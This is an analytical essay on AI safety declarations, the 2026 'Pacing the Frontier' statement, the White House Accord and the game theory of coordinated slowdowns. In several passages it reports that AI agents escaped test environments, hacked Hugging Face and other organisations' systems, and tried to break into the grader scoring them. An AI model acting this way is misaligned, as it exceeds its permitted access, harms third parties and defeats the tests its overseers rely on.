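The meeting became the first in a series called the International Dialogues on AI Safety. The organisers publish each statement with the signers' names and employers.

| Dialogue | Main proposal | Signers from AI developers |
|---|---|---|
| Ditchley Park, October 2023 | Coordinated action on safety research and governance | None from a leading developer |
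| Beijing, March 2024 | Five red lines | Zhang Peng, chief executive of Zhipu AI; Li Hang, head of research at ByteDance |
| Venice, September 2024 | Emergency agreements between countries, and proof of safety from developers | Tang Jie, chief scientist of Zhipu AI; Sam Bowman, a researcher at Anthropic |
| Shanghai, July 2025 | Red lines that outsiders can verify, and measures against AI systems that deceive their makers | Zhu Yibo, co-founder of StepFun; Bowman |

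The Beijing text was the most definite. In the International Dialogues on AI Safety's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the signers proposed red lines "as an international coordination mechanism". No AI system, they wrote, should:

1. be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help,
2. take actions to increase its power unduly,
3. substantially help anyone design weapons of mass destruction,
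4. be able to carry out cyberattacks on its own that cause serious financial losses or similar harm, or
5. be able to consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it might cross the other lines.

These lines are less precise than they look. A company could hand most of its research to AI without crossing the first, provided its staff approved and helped. The fourth depends on how large a loss counts as serious. *An Open Letter on AI and Cybersecurity from the Scientific Community* (2026) reports that by October 2026 several organisations had disclosed that their models had escaped from test environments and compromised other organisations' systems. People can argue about whether any of these incidents crossed the line, and nobody is responsible for deciding.

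The International Dialogues on AI Safety's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, issued in Venice, turned to enforcing the red lines. Developers would have to demonstrate to their own governments that a system would not cross them. An international body could verify that governments enforced this requirement, and countries that didn't comply could lose access to foreign markets. These measures would reduce the gain from racing alone in the two-lab example, but only governments could impose them.

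The fifth dialogue, in London in 2026, dealt with attackers without government backing. Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026) reports the signers' warning that within a year such attackers would gain some of the cyberattack capabilities of states, even with very little technical skill. China and the United States share more interests on this issue than on the AI race, because neither gains when a criminal gang acquires these tools.

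The resemblance to Pugwash is partly deliberate. *International AI safety dialogues* (Guest, Aird and Heide, 2023) drew on research into "track II diplomacy", unofficial talks between people from rival countries, to advise the organisers of such meetings. Heide now runs the Safe AI Forum, which organises this series. As at Pugwash, a few dozen people talk in private, and many of them return. They also get access to officials. The organisers say that senior Chinese officials responded enthusiastically to the Beijing red lines. According to Concordia AI's *Special Edition*, Geoffrey Hinton discussed AI safety privately with Chinese officials in July 2025. The organisers' accounts of the first four dialogues mention no similar meeting with senior American officials.

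Pugwash workshops usually didn't require participants to agree, whereas every dialogue has produced a signed public text. A public text shows outsiders that Chinese and Western scientists agree, which private talks can't do. But participants may hold back ideas their governments or employers wouldn't want to see in print.

### A deadline without a line

In September 2025, during the UN General Assembly, two non-profits launched the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*. Its signers urged governments to agree on red lines, "with robust enforcement mechanisms", by the end of 2026. Over 200 leaders had signed at its launch (Jackson, 2025, *Over 200 Leaders Demand Binding Global AI Rules Before It's Too Late*). The list later grew to more than 300 people and 90 organisations, including 15 winners of the Nobel Prize or the Turing Award, the leading prize in computer science.

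The signers included OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Anthropic's head of information security Jason Clinton, and Ian Goodfellow of Google DeepMind. Zhipu AI, by then called Z.ai, signed as a company. No chief executive of a leading American lab signed.

The organisers gave examples of possible red lines, such as keeping AI out of nuclear launch decisions, but said they were not endorsing any in particular. This probably made the call easier to sign. It also meant that Pachocki and Clinton could each learn from the list of signatories that a senior person at a rival lab wanted limits, but not which limits. The organisers later reported that the same six areas of concern, from weapons of mass destruction to children's safety, had come up at each of their six workshops, though it is much easier to agree on topics than on limits.

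The organisers' practical target was also lower than the call's. They suggested a UN resolution inviting negotiations, or a statement by willing governments to launch them, by the end of 2026.

By early December 2026 governments had not agreed on enforceable red lines. In September the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission had called for mandatory testing of the most advanced models and perhaps an international oversight body, according to Stanciuc's *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (2026). On 9 November nine governments and nine companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), published by the Government of the Netherlands. The developers promised to disclose known risks and to maintain ways of shutting down their models, even during training. But the declaration does not prohibit any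 kind of system, and the United States, China and Google did not sign it. Two weeks later the head of the UN asked countries to establish safeguards within a year, which would be well after the deadline in the call for red lines, according to Euronews' *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year* (2026).

### A prohibition until two conditions are met

The Future of Life Institute released a more demanding text, the *Statement on Superintelligence*, on 22 October 2025 (Bloomberg, *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban*, 2025). The signers wanted a prohibition on developing superintelligence. It would last until scientists broadly agreed that developers would proceed "safely and controllably", and until the public strongly supported the work. Like the Center for AI Safety in 2023, the institute wanted "to create common knowledge", this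 time of how many experts and public figures "oppose a rush to superintelligence".

The signatories included Bengio, Hinton, Prince Harry, former chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff Mike Mullen, Barack Obama's adviser Susan Rice and Donald Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* called them the broadest group ever to sign an open letter about AI safety. By July 2026 there were 71,390 signatures, 5,000 of them from a petition by the campaign group Ekō. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, who had all signed the extinction statement, did not sign this one. Many leading companies had told the public and their investors that superintelligence was their goal, so even a ban on something that doesn't exist yet would be hard for them to accept.

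The limit is also unclear. The statement's preamble describes superintelligence as AI that significantly outperforms all humans on "essentially all" cognitive tasks. The institute's announcement, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), says "most" tasks, which a lab could achieve much sooner. Neither gives a test or an amount of computing power by which all the labs would know to stop at the same point.

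Even prominent supporters disagreed about what the statement asked for. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, said experts wanted to "ban" superintelligence. Russell said, "This is not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", and described it as a request for adequate safety measures. Which of them is right depends on how hard the two conditions are to meet, and the statement doesn't specify who would judge that. The 2015 summit on embryo editing had the same problem with its condition of "broad societal consensus".

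### Unions, churches and voters

In March 2026 another wide coalition announced *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026). AFP's *Left, right and faithful unite to demand human control over AI* (2026) counts 34 principles in it. One repeats the prohibition on superintelligence almost word for word. Others deal with monopolies, chatbots for children, and criminal penalties for executives whose systems cause catastrophic harm. The organisations that endorsed it include the American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA and the Congress of Christian Leaders. (The list also has a network for research on extraterrestrial intelligence, and several groups appear twice, so the total means little.)

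Opposition to superintelligence from teachers and evangelical leaders gives a lab director almost no evidence about whether a rival lab will hold back, but it is more informative to a senator. Unions and churches can mobilise their members at an election, and the presence of both Bannon and Rice on the list suggests that supporting regulation won't mark a politician as belonging to the other party.

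These signatures can still affect the labs by making a law more likely. Suppose that a lab in the two-lab example gets 5 if it races alone, and that a law would reduce that by 4. If a lab thinks the law has a 20 per cent chance of passing, the expected penalty is 0.8, and the lab races whatever it thinks its rival will do. If public pressure raises the chance to 50 per cent, the expected penalty is 2, and the lab holds back if it is more than 2/3 sure that its rival will too.

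Polls measure public opinion better than petitions, whose signers choose themselves. In a national poll that the Future of Life Institute released with its October statement, 64 per cent of Americans said superintelligence should wait for scientific agreement that it is safe and controllable, and 5 per cent supported unregulated development. Tegmark described the second figure as "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence", which counts everyone who didn't choose unregulated development as an opponent of the race. The institute's *New Poll* (2026) asked 1,004 likely voters to choose between opposing statements, and 69 per cent wanted superintelligence prohibited until proven safe. Their choice doesn't show whether they would change their vote over the issue, which is what a senator most needs to know.

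### Could self-interest lead to a moratorium?

A government that wants to please its voters may fear that a rival country will carry on. Roussel and colleagues argue that pausing can still be in each state's interest if losing control would be harmful enough.

In their model, two states each choose to race or to pause. A state that races is more likely to win, but if it does, there is a 15 per cent chance that it loses control, a figure they infer from surveys of researchers. A safe win is worth 1 and a safe loss 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage. Loss of control costs both states C. If the other state pauses, a state does better by pausing too when

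C ≥ qW(1 − e⁻ᴮ)/0.15 − 1,

where q is the other state's chance of winning if both make the same choice, and B measures how much racing helps. For two equal states (q = 1/2), with W = 1 and the lower level of technological uncertainty they consider (which makes B equal to 1.5), the threshold is about 1.6. A similar formula gives 8.9 as the threshold for pausing when the other state races.

| Cost of losing control (a safe win is worth 1) | What each state does | Name in the model |
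|---|---|---|
| Below 1.6 | Races whatever the other does | Preemption |
| 1.6 to 8.9 | Pauses if it expects the other to pause | Trust |
| Above 8.9 | Pauses whatever the other does | Safe Harmony |

If one state is ahead, a fourth outcome is possible, "Subversion", in which the leader pauses and the follower races. This happens, for example, when C is 2 and the leader has an 88 per cent chance of winning if both make the same choice. A warning that convinced both governments equally could therefore make only the leader pause.

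The model probably makes a moratorium look too attractive, because its "pause" is closer to careful development than to a halt. When both states pause, one of them still obtains superintelligence safely, and two equal states each have an even chance of being the one that does. If only one of them pauses and the other races, the pausing state still wins about 18 per cent of the time.

The model also uses a single number for both the danger of racing and the speed it adds, so in the model a state that sees little danger has little to gain by racing. But the governments most eager to race presumably think they can go much faster at little risk. If racing kept its speed advantage and the risk were 1 per cent, the thresholds of 1.6 and 8.9 would rise to about 38 and 171.

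Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that they treat C as known and leave out each state's beliefs about it, which a declaration might change. They argue separately that the perceived cost is rising, but their evidence is mostly Western letters, polls and policies. Two of the seven authors work for the Future of Life Institute, which organised some of those letters.

In July 2026 Xi Jinping spoke publicly about the loss of control over AI, his first known mention of the subject. But DigiChina's *Forum* cautions that his words don't clearly show that China's leaders share the worries of AI safety researchers. An essay published a day earlier in the Communist Party's main theory journal used a broader idea of human control, which included preserving people's own judgement.

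*The Tragedy of Productivity* (Dasdan, 2026) is much more pessimistic. Dasdan treats AI development as a prisoner's dilemma with many players, and rates it as harder to control than nuclear, biological or chemical weapons on most of eight dimensions. But Dasdan assumes rather than proves that racing is always the better strategy, which is the point Roussel and colleagues dispute. Dasdan's main evidence is that development has accelerated despite years of warnings.

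### Whether repeated letters lose force

Ignored warnings can make restraint less likely. Suppose a lab thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that its rival is willing to restrain itself, and that a willing rival would respond publicly to any given appeal 40 per cent of the time. If the rival doesn't respond to one appeal, the lab should lower its estimate to 37.5 per cent, and after three, to about 18 per cent. Since every lab can see the others' silence, this pessimism can become common knowledge.

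Each new signature from the same person also adds less information. Bengio and Russell signed all five dialogue texts, as well as the call for red lines, the superintelligence statement and the Pro-Human Declaration, and their views were clear long before the last of these.

The number of signatures has not fallen. The superintelligence statement has more than twice as many as the 31,810 shown for the pause letter, but some came from celebrities and Ekō's petition, so the total is weak evidence of expert support. The October 2026 letter on cybersecurity is better evidence that a new appeal can still add something. The 420 scientists who signed it asked developers to disconnect models capable of cyberattacks from the internet by default, and to report escapes to a new international body. A company could disconnect its models without waiting for its rivals, and an inspector could check that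 it had done so.

New appeals now follow one another closely. The Arms Control Association's *Nobel Laureates Call for Slowing AI, Nuclear Arms Races* notes that AI developers issued a statement on 29 July 2026, 13 days after Nobel laureates presented theirs in Rome. Several groups making appeals at about the same time may be harder to dismiss, but they also compete for attention.

Governments' texts suggest that incidents influenced them more than letters did. In *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), published by the President of the Republic of Finland, leaders referred to AI systems that had recently got round testing safeguards and exploited vulnerabilities. The Paris signatories said they were building on earlier efforts, including company commitments and a UN Security Council meeting, but they listed no scientists' statement. The scientists' vocabulary has spread, however.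 In September 2026 the UN's human rights chief, Volker Türk, called for common safety limits and independent verification, according to Arete News' *U.N. rights chief pushes AI 'red lines'* (2026).

Some of the labs have also changed their public position. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all asked for strict limits on the same day. Years of letters may have made that request easier to make, but the labs had also seen what their newest models could do.

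## The July 2026 statement by AI company staff and the response of labs and governments

On 28 July 2026 more than a thousand staff of AI companies published a joint statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). Most people who signed earlier calls for limits on AI did not work for the companies they wanted to limit. The statement is about automated AI research, in which AI systems design better AI systems. The signers wrote that the leading companies think they could be close to this, and that progress might then become too fast for anyone to understand or control the results.

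Speed can be dangerous even if each new system is only a little better than the last. Suppose a company takes six months to build a new model, each model halves the time it takes to build the next, and safety tests always take two months. The second model arrives three months after the first, leaving enough time to test the first. The third arrives six weeks after the second, before the tests of the second are complete. From then on, the testers fall further behind with every model.

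The signers thought the world might need "the option to buy time" and asked the US government to back international work on the "tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They did not yet ask anyone to slow down. Fortune (2026) explained that nobody currently has a way to check that companies are slowing down and to apply the same rules to all of them at once.

The signatories' reason for not acting alone was that every company and country is under "intense competitive pressure" to keep going. Leo Gao of OpenAI added in a personal comment that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally". John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, signed because the statement "helps establish common knowledge about the possible need for coordination mechanisms". He also wanted the labs to start designing those mechanisms before the government got involved.

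### Who signed

A 28 July copy of the list, akrolsmir's *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), has 1,134 signatures, 867 of them named and 267 (24 per cent) anonymous.

| Employer | Signatures on 28 July | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 533 | 47% |
| OpenAI | 330 | 29% |
| Google | 191 | 17% |
| Meta | 62 | 5% |
| All others | 18 | 2% |

The statement's website later showed 1,171 signatures, and SmarterX's *OpenAI, Meta, Google and More Just Asked Washington to Slow AI Down* reports more than 1,300. The list grew by only about 15 per cent after the first day, so most signatories had presumably signed before publication, when nobody had to worry about being the only one to sign.

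The senior signers came from several rival companies and included Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic; Jakub Pachocki, chief scientist of OpenAI; Shengjia Zhao, chief scientist of Meta AI; and Jasjeet Sekhon, chief strategy officer of Google DeepMind. Amodei was the only chief executive of a leading lab among the 20 signers at the top of the list.

These signers are better informed than most, because an OpenAI engineer can see what her company's unreleased systems do, but their signatures are harder to interpret as a measure of opinion. The 267 anonymous signers presumably expected some harm from being named. At Anthropic, employees may instead have felt pressure to sign, since the chief executive and several other founders had signed. An employee who disagreed might have found it easier to add her name than to explain why it was missing. The total could therefore understate concern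 at some companies and overstate it at Anthropic.

The site listed each anonymous signer's employer, so a programmer at Meta could see that dozens of colleagues shared her worry. It didn't show how many had declined to sign, whereas the physicists who boycotted missile defence research had published the share of each department that signed. Google's 191 signers come from a company with well over 100,000 employees, most of whom don't work on advanced AI, so their number is weak evidence of opinion among those who do.

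The AI company staff who signed the July 2026 statement did the dangerous work themselves, like the biologists who signed the Berg letter in 1974. But they kept working and asked the government for help, whereas the biologists had suspended their own experiments. The AI Daily Brief's *The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down* (2026) lists critics' immediate complaints, including regulatory capture, virtue signalling, naivety about China, and the oddity of asking Washington to stop work that the industry could stop itself.

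The last complaint is partly unfair, because a lab that stops alone leaves its rivals racing and gets the worst payoff in the two-lab game. But the signers had more bargaining power than they used. OpenAI would have struggled to replace 330 people at once, and the signers didn't threaten to leave together.

### The Hugging Face incident

About a week before the staff published their statement, OpenAI disclosed that some of its AI agents had escaped from a controlled test and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source AI models. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), Anthropic's chief executive describes the agents as a swarm that attacked targets unrelated to their task, sacrificed themselves for the group's success, and tried to break into the "grader" scoring their performance. Nobody was hurt, and the economic damage was small.

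Other companies had the same problem as OpenAI. Anthropic reported four cases in which its Claude models had reached the internet from a test environment and entered other organisations' systems without permission. Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that Meta also disclosed a testing incident.

The statement does not mention these incidents, and its argument about automated research does not depend on any agent having escaped. But the timing makes the statement's influence hard to judge, because anyone who acted on AI safety after July could have been responding to the incidents. On 3 September, for example, the state legislators behind three AI safety laws published *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (2026). They began with reports of agents hacking companies and cheating on tests, which they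 called "a warning shot to us all".

### Amodei's three steps

Amodei wrote in his essay of 12 September that a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about controlling stronger ones. He thought researchers could now learn a great deal from existing models, and that even an extra year or two would greatly reduce the danger.

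He said he had changed his mind because AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, as it helped to build its own successors, and because the Hugging Face incident had shown what a misaligned swarm might do. He feared that within six to twelve months such a swarm could take over the whole internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. He used the phrase "pacing the frontier" and linked it to the staff statement, but he did not say the statement had persuaded him. He had signed it six weeks earlier, so it more likely expressed his view than caused it.

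His plan had three steps:

1. Each company gives outside evaluators the kind of access its own employees have, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents.
2. AI companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to "the rate of unchecked AI progress".
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

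Anthropic immediately committed to the first step on its own. It is the only step a company can take without its rivals, and the only one that does not have to slow anyone down. Amodei said that pacing meant taking "adequate time" to make models safe, without halting training, but even a rival that agreed would have to guess how much time Anthropic considered adequate.

The responses came within hours. *Sam Altman and Elon Musk back Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (Wheatley, 2026) reports that Altman agreed about pacing and wrote that OpenAI would accept evaluators on the same terms, saying "we will do the same". Outsiders could later check whether OpenAI had kept that promise. Musk wrote, "Dario is right," but made no commitment.

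In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, the political scientist Dave Karpf (2026) accepts that Amodei is sincerely worried but thinks the worry comes second to his commercial ambitions. Anthropic was ahead of its rivals and preparing to sell shares to the public, and Karpf writes that Amodei was "not worried enough to delay going public". He also argues that every part of the plan would benefit Anthropic.

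He has a point about who gains. If all companies slow down equally, the leader stays ahead, so a call to slow down asks for less sacrifice from the leader than from the others. By the same reasoning, Altman's and Musk's agreement should be stronger evidence that they were willing to hold back, but only if they expected the plan to go ahead, because otherwise agreeing required no sacrifice.

Karpf also noticed that nobody could read the essay neutrally. People who trust Amodei see a responsible leader, and those who don't trust him see a salesman, so the essay could not make his intentions common knowledge.

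### The president's answer

President Trump had already rejected the idea during a visit to Ireland, arguing that it would give China an advantage. On 14 September he called it a "sick conspiracy" and said that the only guardrail AI needed was "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". Three days later, Grech (2026) pointed out in *Dario Is Right* that neither Altman nor Musk had defended the position they had just endorsed. A rival lab could take their silence as a sign that their support would not survive even mild political pressure.

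David Sacks, an AI adviser to Trump, had made a fuller case against regulation in August. He said an AI agency would be "a DMV for AI", referring to the American offices that issue driving licences and are notorious for their queues. He argued that models would wait for approval while China, which would not adopt the same rules, moved ahead. Fortune (2026) replied that plenty of industries thrive despite safety regulation. This answers the complaint about delay but not the one about China, because an airline whose aircraft must pass inspection does not usually lose its market to a foreign rival that skips inspection.

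The administration nevertheless took steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents when Xi Jinping made a state visit to the United States in September. Washington and Moscow set up their own hotline in 1963, after their messages had travelled too slowly during the Cuban missile crisis. An AI hotline could serve a similar purpose if an escaped agent attacked computers in the other country, whose government might otherwise think the attack was deliberate. Neither government could use it to check whether the other was restraining its labs. Soon after the visit, Trump rejected calls to work with China on AI safety (The Star, *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety*, 2026).

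### The White House Accord

On 29 September Trump and six executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the term he had told federal agencies to use instead of "artificial intelligence". The executives were Amodei, Musk, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI and Jensen Huang of the chip-maker Nvidia. Neither Pichai nor Zuckerberg had signed the extinction statement three years earlier.

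The companies accepted four layers of control:

1. internal controls that monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and use, and keep it from hacking other systems,
2. an internal team that checks that the controls work,
3. an independent outside auditor who also checks them, and
4. an independent committee of the board that receives everyone's reports and makes sure that the company fixes any problems.

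The executives also agreed to meet regularly to work out safety standards. Trump called the accord "morally binding", compared it to a constitution and praised the industry's "tremendous self-policing". The accord created no legal duties but left open the possibility of "laws or regulations" later. Gold and Talcott (2026) raised the question of enforcement in *Trump, Johnson preview a new AI self-policing pact*, before the text was public.

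*Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Amodei told reporters the accord was only "a start", while Sacks announced that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. Trump and Amodei both signed the accord two weeks after Trump had dismissed Amodei's concern as a conspiracy. They could do so because it did not address their disagreement over whether anyone should slow down.

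Just before the accord, models at three companies had entered other people's systems, and these incidents explain its contents much better than the staff statement does. The accord deals with such intrusions, but it provides neither the international effort nor the tools for controlling the speed of development that the staff had asked for. The staff may still have made it easier for their employers to sign, since executives could hardly call an audit excessive when their own chief scientists had publicly asked for more.

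### From promises to dates

The White House task force responsible for AI adopted its charter in mid-October, according to *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026). The accord had no deadlines until 3 December, when the task force met the six companies. By 31 December each company is to form its internal safety team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls. By 31 January 2027 each is to have minimum standards for the controls and to "aim to hold" a meeting of the board committee. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) notes that the promises remain voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

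The dates make the accord easier to monitor. Anyone, including the other five companies, can see in January whether a company has named an auditor. But a company can meet every deadline with a weak auditor and a vague timetable. The signatories also have not fully defined the "key areas" that their controls must monitor, according to 凤凰网's *白宫超级智能工作组与六家企业会面，要求年底前落实AI模型安全监督机制* (2026), a Chinese report on the meeting.

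In November, Amodei asked for more in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), which outlines a federal law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and measures to pace the frontier as a whole. He still considered a complete pause neither feasible nor desirable. He wanted states to remain free to pass stricter laws in most areas, and companies to remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness, even if they comply with the federal law.

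These positions weaken the charge of regulatory capture, since a company that wanted easy protection from rivals and lawsuits would normally ask for one national rule and immunity for anyone who followed it. Zvi Mowshowitz, who thinks Anthropic's precautions are woefully inadequate, agrees with Amodei on both points. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he objects instead to the company's basic strategy of leading the industry so that others will copy its safety practices, because staying in the lead also induces them to race.

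The table separates what people had said by early December from what they had done.

| Subject | Public promise or endorsement | Change in conduct |
|---|---|---|
| Embedded evaluators | Anthropic and OpenAI | Anthropic has begun working with evaluators |
| Internal controls and audits | Six companies | First deadlines fall on 31 December |
| A slower pace | Amodei, Altman and Musk | No common limit |
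| Cooperation with China | Amodei asked for it, Trump rejected a broader effort | Steps towards an incident hotline |

### Whether the labs slowed down

The companies showed little sign of slowing down that autumn. On the day Brockman signed the accord, OpenAI presented products meant to make AI more persistent and independent, including a personal assistant. During Altman's speech at that event, as Basu recounts, the *New York Times* reported that OpenAI's leaders had dismissed internal safety warnings months before its agents first broke into other organisations' computers. Altman said his company would postpone selling shares to the public until it could "make confident safety decisions", but OpenAI was also reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors. Anthropic went ahead with its planned share sale and warned buyers that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential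 risks to humanity". In September, Cheng (2026), in *Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's Move to Slow AI*, had doubted that the labs' agreement would be a turning point, because other forces were still pushing them to speed up.

Counting product launches, however, would not show whether a lab had slowed its research. A lab could postpone a launch by three months to run more tests and meanwhile use the unreleased model to design the next one. Its launches would slow while its research sped up. The staff statement was about this kind of internal use, which only insiders can observe. Conversely, a lab that had slowed its research might go on launching products based on existing models.

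In one clear case of delay in 2026, Anthropic suspended its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks to comply with export controls, Fortune reported in July. No declaration caused the suspension. The government had shown that it could hold a model back, although it had few published rules for doing so.

### Which game the labs are playing

A lab that feels unable to slow down alone could be in either an assurance game or a prisoner's dilemma, depending on whether it would also hold back if it were certain that its rivals would. No lab has yet had that certainty. The best evidence for an assurance game is that people at competing companies publicly asked for joint restraint, and that OpenAI immediately matched Anthropic's offer on evaluators. But evaluators barely slow a lab down, so a lab in a prisoner's dilemma could have made the same offer.

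Automated research may be pushing the labs towards a prisoner's dilemma. If a small lead lets a company build better AI researchers, which build still better ones, its rivals may never catch up. A company that races while the others hold back would then gain much more than it could in an ordinary contest for customers. Investors seem to be betting on something like this, since Basu reports that Anthropic was aiming for a valuation above $2 trillion.

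The employees may also have different incentives from their employers. An engineer gains much less than her company does from winning the race but would bear the full effects of any disaster, so she may prefer joint restraint even where the company would rather race. Her signature is good evidence of her preferences but weaker evidence of what the company will do.

Employees can change a company's incentives, though. When people join Anthropic because of some responsible practice, Amodei asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. After a few have done so, he says, those companies become much more interested in the practice. If enough engineers did the same over the speed of development, a company that raced alone would lose staff. Mowshowitz likes this mechanism but warns that candidates who want to fit in at Anthropic may cite the practice whether or not they care about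 it, which would give the other companies a false impression of what recruits want.

Even in an assurance game, cooperation gets harder as the number of players grows. Suppose each of the accord's six signatories will hold back only if it is at least two-thirds sure that all the others will. If it judges the other five independently, it needs to be about 92 per cent sure of each. Now add one Chinese lab that everyone thinks is 50 per cent likely to hold back. The chance that all the others hold back is then at most 50 per cent, which is below the two-thirds threshold, so the American companies race however much they trust one another.

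The six might avoid this if they were far enough ahead to ignore the outsider for a while. But a leader can gain no more time than the length of its lead, whatever speed it chooses. Suppose the six are eight months ahead of the Chinese labs and cut their own speed in half. The Chinese labs catch up by half a month every month and draw level after 16 months. In that time the Americans have made eight months' worth of progress, so they have gained eight extra months. If they slow only to three-quarters of full speed, they stay ahead for 32 months but still gain only eight.

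The year or two Amodei hopes for would therefore require a lead that long, a slower rival, or an agreement with China. A rival that mainly copies the leader would slow down by itself. Amodei wants to keep restricting exports to China while seeking a safety agreement. Mowshowitz notes that Amodei supports three bills in Congress to this end, including the Chip Security Act and the AI Overwatch Act.

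The Internet Governance Project (2026), a group of internet policy scholars, saw a contradiction soon after the staff statement appeared. Pacing needs worldwide collective action, including cooperation with the country that Anthropic regards as an adversary. Export controls and cooperation can coexist, as they did when the United States restricted exports to the Soviet Union and signed arms treaties with it. But the scholars are right that the two are in tension, because a government that cannot buy the best chips will suspect that a proposal to slow down is another way of keeping it behind.

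### What antitrust law allows

In the United States, it could be illegal for the heads of the six companies to meet and agree on a speed, though this would seem to be the simplest solution. The Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade, and courts normally treat an agreement to limit output as illegal without asking whether it did any good. Amodei acknowledges that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging, and will require government support".

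Good intentions are a poor defence in antitrust cases. In 1978 the US Supreme Court ruled against an engineers' society that had banned competitive bidding on the grounds that cheap engineering would endanger the public. The court held that Congress had already decided in favour of competition, so the engineers could not defend the ban by arguing that competition was dangerous. An AI company that agreed with its rivals to delay a training run would have to make a very similar argument.

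Antitrust regulators have reason to be suspicious when companies jointly slow a technology down, because outsiders can struggle to tell whether the companies are avoiding a dangerous race or an expensive improvement. In 1969 the Justice Department accused the large American car makers of having agreed for years not to compete in developing pollution-control equipment. The companies settled without admitting guilt.

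An invitation to the White House would not necessarily protect the companies either. In 1940 the Supreme Court rejected oil companies' defence that federal officials had known of their scheme to prop up petrol prices and gone along with it. Regular meetings about safety standards, like those in the accord, are usually lawful if each company remains free to compete. A shared limit on how fast the companies develop new models would be much riskier legally without an act of Congress or some other formal approval.

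Competitors have broad protection from antitrust liability when they jointly petition the government, even if the law they want would restrict competition. This may help explain why *Pacing the Frontier* addressed its request to the US government and not to its signers' employers. The law also allows each company to announce its own policy and respond to the policies others announce. For example, Altman could lawfully copy Anthropic's policy on evaluators, as long as the two companies had not agreed on it beforehand.

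Public statements are more valuable to AI companies than to most other groups, because AI executives can't safely give each other private assurances and have to rely on what they say in public. The biologists of 1974 worked in university laboratories that did not sell competing products, so they could telephone one another and agree to stop. Public statements can also be legally risky, because regulators have treated some public remarks by executives as invitations to collude. A chief executive's lawyers would probably try to stop him from announcing that his company would slow down if two named rivals did the same, even though that is the kind of conditional promise an assurance game calls for.

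### What embedded evaluators can check

Amodei compares embedded evaluators to bank supervisors who work alongside a bank's staff. His example is METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems and investigated the Hugging Face incident. Evaluators with an employee's access could see a secret training run as it started, while an outsider might not learn of it until the finished model appeared.

Karpf thinks the comparison fails because banks accept supervisors only when the law forces them to. He also asks who would pay the evaluators. Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000, and he expects that evaluators doing similar work alongside its staff for a fifth of the salary will eventually apply for one. If Anthropic's own backers paid for matching salaries, the evaluators would depend on the people they were supposed to check. His example is Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that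 approved Enron's misleading books before Enron collapsed in 2001. He also cites a critic writing as SE Gyges, who argues that Anthropic could take away any authority METR has over it.

Deterrence, however, requires less of an evaluator than Karpf assumes. In the earlier example of two labs that play a prisoner's dilemma every month, restraint paid if cheating came to light within ten months. Suppose instead that an evaluator has a probability d of exposing a secret race in any given month. With the same payoffs and discounting, cheating is worth

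(5 + 18d) / (0.1 + 0.9d)

in total, while restraint is worth 40. Restraint is at least as good once d reaches 1/18, or about 6 per cent a month. An overworked and underpaid evaluator could manage that.

The evaluator doesn't need the power to punish anyone, because the rival lab does that by going back to racing. A company could expel its evaluators, but the rival would probably notice, as American officials did when Russia suspended nuclear inspections.

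This works only if the evaluators are free to publish what they find, or at least to warn other labs, since a report that stays inside the company deters nobody. The evaluators also need a definite limit to check, and the companies have not agreed on one. An evaluator whom the company has fully captured cannot expose it. And if automated research let a lab win outright within a few months, the lab would have little reason to fear how its rivals would respond once they found out.

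Karpf's argument is stronger when the company is willing to take the risk. If executives decide to train a dangerous model and haven't promised a rival that they won't, an evaluator can only object. Stopping them takes a regulator with legal powers or, as Karpf suggests, large fines. He overstates his disagreement with Amodei here, since the September essay had already called on governments to require evaluators at every leading company.

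A government office can lose its independence too. The main American centre for AI safety, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, is a division of the Commerce Department. In November PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that officials there had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. If they answer to a president who has called the case for pacing a conspiracy, foreign governments and rival labs will have less reason to believe them when they say that an American company is holding back.
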